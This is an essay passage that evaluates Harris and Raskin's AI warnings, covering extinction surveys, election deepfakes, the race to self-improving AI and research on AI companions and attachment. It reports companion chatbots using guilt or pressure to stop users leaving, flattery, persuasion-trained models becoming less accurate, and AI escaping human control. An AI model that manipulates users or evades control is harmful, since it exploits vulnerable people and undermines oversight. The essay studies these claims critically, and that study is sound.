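Harris acknowledged part of this difference in the talk when he described the second contact as AI that is "not even optimizing for anything particularly". He listed harms including automated hacking, blackmail, scams and fake religions. Most of these come from people misusing a capable tool, and a scammer can use a subscription chatbot as easily as one that carries advertisements. Changing the business model, Harris's main remedy in 2019, would therefore do little to prevent them. His original mechanism reappears mainly in the prediction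 that chatbots would enter a "race to intimacy".

Harris has since proposed a more literal connection between social media and generative AI. In an April 2026 interview with Chris Williamson, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he discussed the "representational rot" that comes from training AI on social media data. If he is right, social media feeds could damage chatbots even when chatbot companies have no interest in holding users' attention.

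### "Half of AI researchers"

Near the start of the talk, Harris said that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they can't control AI. He asked whether the audience would board a plane if half its engineers gave it those odds of crashing.

The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 responded. It put the question about control to a random subset, and the median among the 162 who answered was 10%. The question covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", a phrase Harris left out. Another subset answered the same question about AI advances in general and gave a median of 5%, although the broader event can't be less likely than the narrower one. AI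 Impacts suggested that the discrepancy came from noise, or from a bias that makes specific scenarios seem more probable.

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt called Harris's claim false in the Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, noting that only 81 people had put the probability at 10% or more. The small number is less of a problem than she implies, because a random sample of 162 people has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A more serious worry is that researchers who fear AI may have been more likely to respond.

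Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using the larger 2023 edition. The invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had barely thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. That edition also supports Harris's number, although he picked the most alarming of several similar results. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 51% of the 661 people who answered the control question chose 10% or more. Two other wordings produced 47% and 41%. On a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes, the share fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

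The comparison with a plane is weaker than the number, because aircraft engineers have crash records and test flights, whereas AI researchers were guessing about machines that nobody had built. Grace says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She values them mainly because they disprove the idea that nobody who works on AI is worried. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among skilled forecasters and 3% among AI experts.

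In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. The 4,260 usable responses came from about 4% of the people invited. Even if the sample is representative, the two surveys are compatible, since a person can believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about something that is already happening.

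### The election forecast and the charge of hype

Raskin's boldest forecast was that "2024 will be the last human election". He explained that human candidates would remain as figureheads, but whoever had more computing power would win. AI would write messages and test them on the whole population, while bots spent years befriending voters. He added that this had arguably started in 2012, which makes the forecast hard to disprove, but on any ordinary reading it was wrong. Someone did clone Joe Biden's voice for robocalls in New Hampshire in January 2024. But Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes and found that half weren't meant to deceive. They thought the rest would have been cheap to make without AI.

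Raskin's worry about persuasion has held up better. He imagined "AlphaPersuade", a system that would practice against itself until it was more persuasive than any human. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported on political conversations between 19 language models and nearly 77,000 British adults. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. However, the participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

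Weiss-Blatt complained more broadly that Harris and Raskin made software sound like a monster, for instance by calling it "Gollem-class AI". Steven Levy of WIRED, who saw the New York version, found it "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse," as quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*. Harris also signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, according to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI*. AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues objected to similar rhetoric in the letter, which they said focused on imagined future minds and neglected the harm companies were already doing.

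This criticism of the talk is only partly fair. Harris and Raskin said they weren't there to discuss the "AGI apocalypse", in which AI outgrows human control, and they spent much of their time on scams, cloned voices and children's safety. But they had opened the talk with the risk of human extinction. They also prepared listeners poorly for a reasonable question by warning that it would feel like gaslighting when friends asked to see the harm.

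Raskin gave a general reply in 2026, in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*. He said that the aim was clarity, not fear, and that "pretty much everything we predicted starting in 2013 and 2014 has come true". That assessment is generous, given the later research on YouTube.

### The race for superintelligence

By 2026 Harris was using social media mainly to introduce larger dangers. On The Great Simplification he called it a "little baby AI" and moved on to mass unemployment, surveillance, concentrated power and AI that escapes human control. He and Raskin had set aside the last of these in 2023. Harris argued that AI's benefits can't offset that risk, because an AI that cures cancer does nothing to stop another from going rogue, and a rogue AI could wipe out the benefit of the cure.

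Raskin explained the race on Masters of Scale. A company that automates coding can automate AI research, its systems can then improve their successors, and the first company to get there might gain a lead that nobody could close. The 2023 talk included an early version of this idea: "nukes don't make stronger nukes. But AI makes stronger AI." The idea has held up much better than the election forecast. Raskin said that by 2026, people inside the labs were telling him that humans there directed the coding but wrote hardly any code themselves.

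The public has also become more interested. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off a wide argument about the odds of extinction. Harris appears in *The AI Doc*, a documentary released that March, and had hoped it would be "kind of like 'An Inconvenient Truth'" for AI. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) objected that the film places him between optimists and doomers. She pointed out that the Center had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly to coordinate messaging among people who work on existential risk.

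Harris still uses environmental language, describing social media and AI as a "technosphere" that depends on society and the biosphere and imposes externalities on both. But the 2019 comparison likened attention to oil, while Raskin's newer one likens AI itself to oil. Governments that live off oil revenue have little reason to invest in their people, and Raskin fears an "intelligence curse" in which countries that live off AI neglect theirs. His argument is about who holds power, and it would apply even if AI caused no pollution of any kind.

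Climate change is also a poor model for loss of control. Greenhouse gases come from billions of sources and cause harm gradually, and an oil executive can expect to escape the worst of it. With AI, a single company could lose control of a system, and its executives might be among the victims. If they believed this, they would have a stronger selfish reason to stop than oil executives do. Raskin therefore expects any deal between the United States and China to be "coordination by self-interest", and he and Harris more often compare AI with nuclear weapons. The climate comparison works better for unemployment and surveillance, which would spread as more employers and governments adopted AI.

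## AI companions and the commercial use of attachment

In their 2023 talk, Harris and Raskin predicted that the race for attention would become a race to intimacy, with AI companies competing for the closest relationship in each user's life. Their example was Replika, an app that gives people a chatbot friend that is always available. Harris pointed out that none of this was illegal. Raskin expected companies to win the race with AlphaPersuade, his imagined persuasion system, and a related system he called "AlphaFlirt".

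AlphaPersuade would learn by playing a game in which two copies of a model each get a secret topic and try to make the other say positive things about it. Training would then strengthen whatever worked. Raskin based the idea on AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go after playing itself millions of times. But the rules of Go determine the winner, whereas winning Raskin's game depends on persuading another model. A system trained this way would become very good at persuading copies of itself, which may not be the same as persuading people.

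More simply, companies can ask people which of two replies they prefer and train on the answers. This may already favor friendliness. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behavior, such as simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. The average rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. That fits the prediction, though companies could get the same result without aiming for intimacy, by training on what people like in a short conversation.

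Harris and Raskin were less accurate about the kind of product people would use. A third of the 2,028 British adults whom Kirk and colleagues surveyed had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (Laine Perfas, 2026) gives the US figure as more than a quarter of adults.

### From attention to attachment

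*Welcome to the Attachment Economy*, a January 2026 newsletter from the Center for Humane Technology, describes human connection as "the next extractive economy". On this account, social media companies sold people's focus, and chatbot companies are now selling people's capacity to bond. The argument comes largely from Zak Stein, a researcher who founded a coalition to study psychological harm from AI.

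Psychologists use "attachment" for the system that bonds infants to their caregivers and shapes later relationships. In the Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*, Stein argues that capturing attachment does deeper damage than capturing attention, because attachment forms a person's identity. He compares attention problems to substance abuse, which might be treated by detoxing, and chatbot attachment to a bad relationship that a person has to leave and then grieve.

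Newspapers mostly cover "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that develop during long chatbot use. Stein worries more about what he calls subclinical attachment disorders, in which people come to prefer intimacy with machines without showing symptoms a doctor would diagnose. He distinguishes this from the love children have always had for teddy bears, because a teddy bear doesn't try to convince a child that it is real, and it helps the child learn to manage without a parent for a while.

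If Stein is right, the fossil-fuel comparison fits attachment better than it fits attention. Attention comes back the next day, but someone who has lost the habit of human closeness might need years to recover it, so the harm could accumulate. The dozens of cases Stein has analyzed don't establish this. They can show that severe harm occurs alongside chatbot use, but not how many people have the milder disorder.

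His proposed brain mechanism is also speculative. He thinks that people use "mirror neurons" to read each other's minds, and that spending hours trying to do this with a chatbot, which he says has no inner state, could weaken their grip on reality. But novel readers also spend hours imagining the minds of people who don't exist. Unlike novels, chatbots reply to people and claim to care about them, and if chatbots are dangerous, this is probably the reason, rather than their lack of a mind.

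### How attachment could make money

The commercial argument starts with a companion that is available at any hour, remembers what users have told it, flatters them and expresses care. Users confide in it and come to rely on it, so they use it more or keep paying. The company then has a reason to make the next version more appealing in the same ways.

Kirk and colleagues tested the early steps by having the adults in their survey talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones made people about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and raised reliance and self-disclosure by 2 or 3 points. People at first found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth session the gap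 had shrunk to 4 points. Some participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that researchers associate with addiction. There was about one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who got a warmer version instead of a colder one.

Memory of past conversations had little effect on attachment, even though participants noticed it. The warmest version produced less attachment than a moderately warm one, so a company that kept adding warmth would eventually reduce attachment. Because the researchers told everyone to chat daily, the trial couldn't show whether attached people choose to use a chatbot more or pay more for it.

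The last step depends on the business model. A company that sells subscriptions has less reason to maximize minutes than one that sells advertising, but it wants to keep its customers from canceling, and attachment gives them a reason to stay. Its ideal customer might use the chatbot only briefly each day but keep subscribing for twenty years. Harris presented subscriptions in 2019 as one way out of the attention economy, but for AI companions they could make the problem worse. This is probably the best argument for treating the attachment economy as something new, and it is stronger than the argument from neuroscience.

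Some companies try to keep users from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had simulated users say goodbye 200 times to each of six companion apps. In five of the apps, 37% of the replies used guilt, a teasing hint or some other pressure to keep the user there. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

The results don't consistently match how the apps make money. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried advertising and had the highest rates, at 59% and 57%, but Chai also carried advertising and had the lowest rate of the five, at 13.5%. Replika and Character.AI, which had no advertising, fell in between. The audit also doesn't show that anyone designed the replies. In some of them, the character physically stops the user from leaving, and the model could easily be imitating fiction from its training data.

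The tactics keep people in the conversation, at least for a minute or two. In an experiment with 1,161 American adults, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a polite farewell and 98 seconds after the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say. Curiosity, not enjoyment, helped explain the extra time. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that such replies also made people more inclined to quit the app, which makes them a poor way to keep subscribers. A company that wanted lasting attachment would do better to let people leave happy, and that strategy would be much harder to detect in an audit.

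### Short relief and longer effects

De Freitas also produced some of the best evidence in favor of companions. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), he and his co-authors proposed that companions help mainly by making people feel heard. Their experiments supported this, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. But Stein worries that chatbots will replace friends, so a stranger is a weak comparison, and the experiments lasted a week at most. A 21-day trial by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, which compared a companion with daily word games, found no overall effect on people's social lives.

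The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues also found no lasting benefit from warmth. Participants felt a little better right after talking to a warmer version, but after four weeks their emotional and social health was no different from that of people who used a colder one. People who had discussed personal matters ended up slightly worse off emotionally (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who had discussed politics.

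OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a similar trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so something else, such as the season, could explain the fall.

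In the most worrying result, people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers adjusted for how people had scored at the start, but participants chose how long to talk, so those whose month was going badly may have used the chatbot more. The randomized comparisons gave small, mixed results. For example, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less emotionally dependent. This is some evidence against the theory that confiding in a chatbot makes people depend on it, though Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations raised reliance by about 9 points compared with political ones.

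These trials involved light use, averaging about five minutes a day in the OpenAI and MIT trial, so researchers have had to look elsewhere for people with established chatbot relationships. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. Only 12% said companionship was their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner".

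In a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower on a well-being scale than other users, about the same as the gap between single people and people in relationships. The gap was wider among those who disclosed more about themselves, but only under one of the two ways of identifying companionship use. Heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being. The headline of the university's announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), implies causation. A survey taken at one moment can't support that, because unhappy people may be the ones who seek out companions and tell them the most.

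The same group surveyed users again about a year later, and 439 of 1,182 people responded (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This indirect link between chatbot engagement and well-being was only about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers measured all three in the same survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots replaced time with friends or people turned to chatbots because they already had less company. Heavier users and happier people were also less likely to return.

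About a quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots altogether. Any attachment they had formed hadn't kept them as customers, which counts against the idea that companions generally capture people permanently.

Average effects may also hide opposite effects on different people. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, suggests that the same system can intensify whatever emotional state a person brings to it. Linthicum and six colleagues wrote the report *AI Companions* (2026) after a Stanford workshop, and they treat the net effect on users and society as an open question. Anthropic, which sells the chatbot Claude, co-organized the workshop, but the academic evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion. The best causal evidence of harm is still the trial in which giving up AI assistants for two weeks made people slightly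 less lonely, though most of its participants used ChatGPT for work. None of the main studies cited here enrolled children.

### Victims who can sue

The best-known lawsuits involve children. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app's design had caused Setzer's death.

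In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and encouraged his suicide in April 2025. They blame design choices that closely match the mechanism the Center describes, including memory, flattery and humanlike displays of empathy. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. The Center advised the legal teams in both cases, so its theory of attachment has shaped how plaintiffs argue.

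These cases don't look much like climate change. Nobody can trace a particular flood victim's loss to a particular power station, but the Raines can show a jury their son's conversations. The law already has a remedy for a product whose design injures an identifiable person. Product law also doesn't rely on the vague baseline in the word "downgrading". In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) count a person as harmed if they are worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Courts in product cases often make the second comparison by asking whether the company could have used a safer design.

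However, courts in liability cases hear from the families of people who died and not from people who are alive because of a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped prevent their suicide, though such reports are hard to verify. A company that feared only lawsuits might end every conversation about distress, including the ones that help.

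As with social media, lawsuits would miss harm to people who don't use the product. Zhang and colleagues argue that when people spend their evenings with a chatbot, their friends and relatives lose company, even if they have never used one themselves. If this externality is real, it is spread thinly over many people, none of whom could sue because a friend calls less often. The climate comparison may therefore hold for this milder harm, although the evidence for it is the weakest.

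State legislatures have started with the severe cases. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's followed in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to make clear that the chatbot isn't human. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours during a conversation, while California requires one for users the company knows to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. California also lets injured users sue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept minors from using companions that might foreseeably harm them, because he feared it would amount to a ban.

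### Borrowed rules and older loneliness

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and argues that many copy rules that already fail for social media, such as age checks for every user, time limits and blanket bans for minors. Ambrose also warns against moral panic and the "addiction" narrative, and says lawmakers should stop blaming flattery.

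Ambrose accepts that suicides and other recent tragedies show a need for regulation. He wants rules for conversations about suicide, better parental controls and a setting that lets parents mark a device as a child's. Parents could set time limits themselves, though this would help least where they don't know that their child has a relationship with an AI companion.

If attachment differs from attention, the Center should agree with its critic that rules made for attention shouldn't work on attachment. Kirk and colleagues produced measurable attachment with five to ten minutes of conversation a day, so a reminder after three hours would never have reached their participants. Stein's own proposals would change the product itself. He wants chatbots that keep to a narrow task, leave praise to humans and are boring by design. An AI math tutor, for example, would teach math and let a teacher or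 parent congratulate the student.

They disagree more about flattery. Psychologist Anat Perry told Laine Perfas that people need friends who will sometimes tell them to get out of bed or apologize, and that a chatbot that always agrees never does this. That is a plausible reason to regulate flattery, although the trials so far have tested warmth more directly than agreement.

David Sacks, as White House AI czar, also called the alarm over AI psychosis a "moral panic". The Center for Humane Technology replies that the headline cases are early warnings, and that researchers spent a decade studying social media while a generation suffered. This reply assumes that social media did the damage the Center attributes to it, which the evidence only partly supports. But the reply doesn't depend entirely on that history. Talayeh Aledavood, a researcher quoted in Aalto University's *AI companions can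 comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026), says that "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us". That uncertainty is a much stronger reason for limited precautions, such as a procedure for responding to suicidal users, than for keeping every teenager away from chatbots.

Another objection is that people were lonely before AI companions existed. A therapist who commented on the Center's article argued that decades of policy had already eroded people's connections, and that companions are both "symptom and accelerant" of the problem. Stein partly agrees, but he blames the attention economy for making people lonely. It can't be the only cause, because the political scientist Robert Putnam documented the decline of American social life in *Bowling Alone* in 2000, before Facebook existed. In the survey of Character.AI users, people with fewer close friends and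 relatives were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, which also fits the therapist's account.

Existing loneliness doesn't excuse a company that makes it worse. American courts generally hold a defendant responsible for the whole injury even if the victim was unusually fragile. But existing loneliness does change what a remedy can achieve. If an AI companion is made less engaging, someone who used it instead of seeing friends might go back to seeing them, while someone who would otherwise have been alone may just lose companionship.
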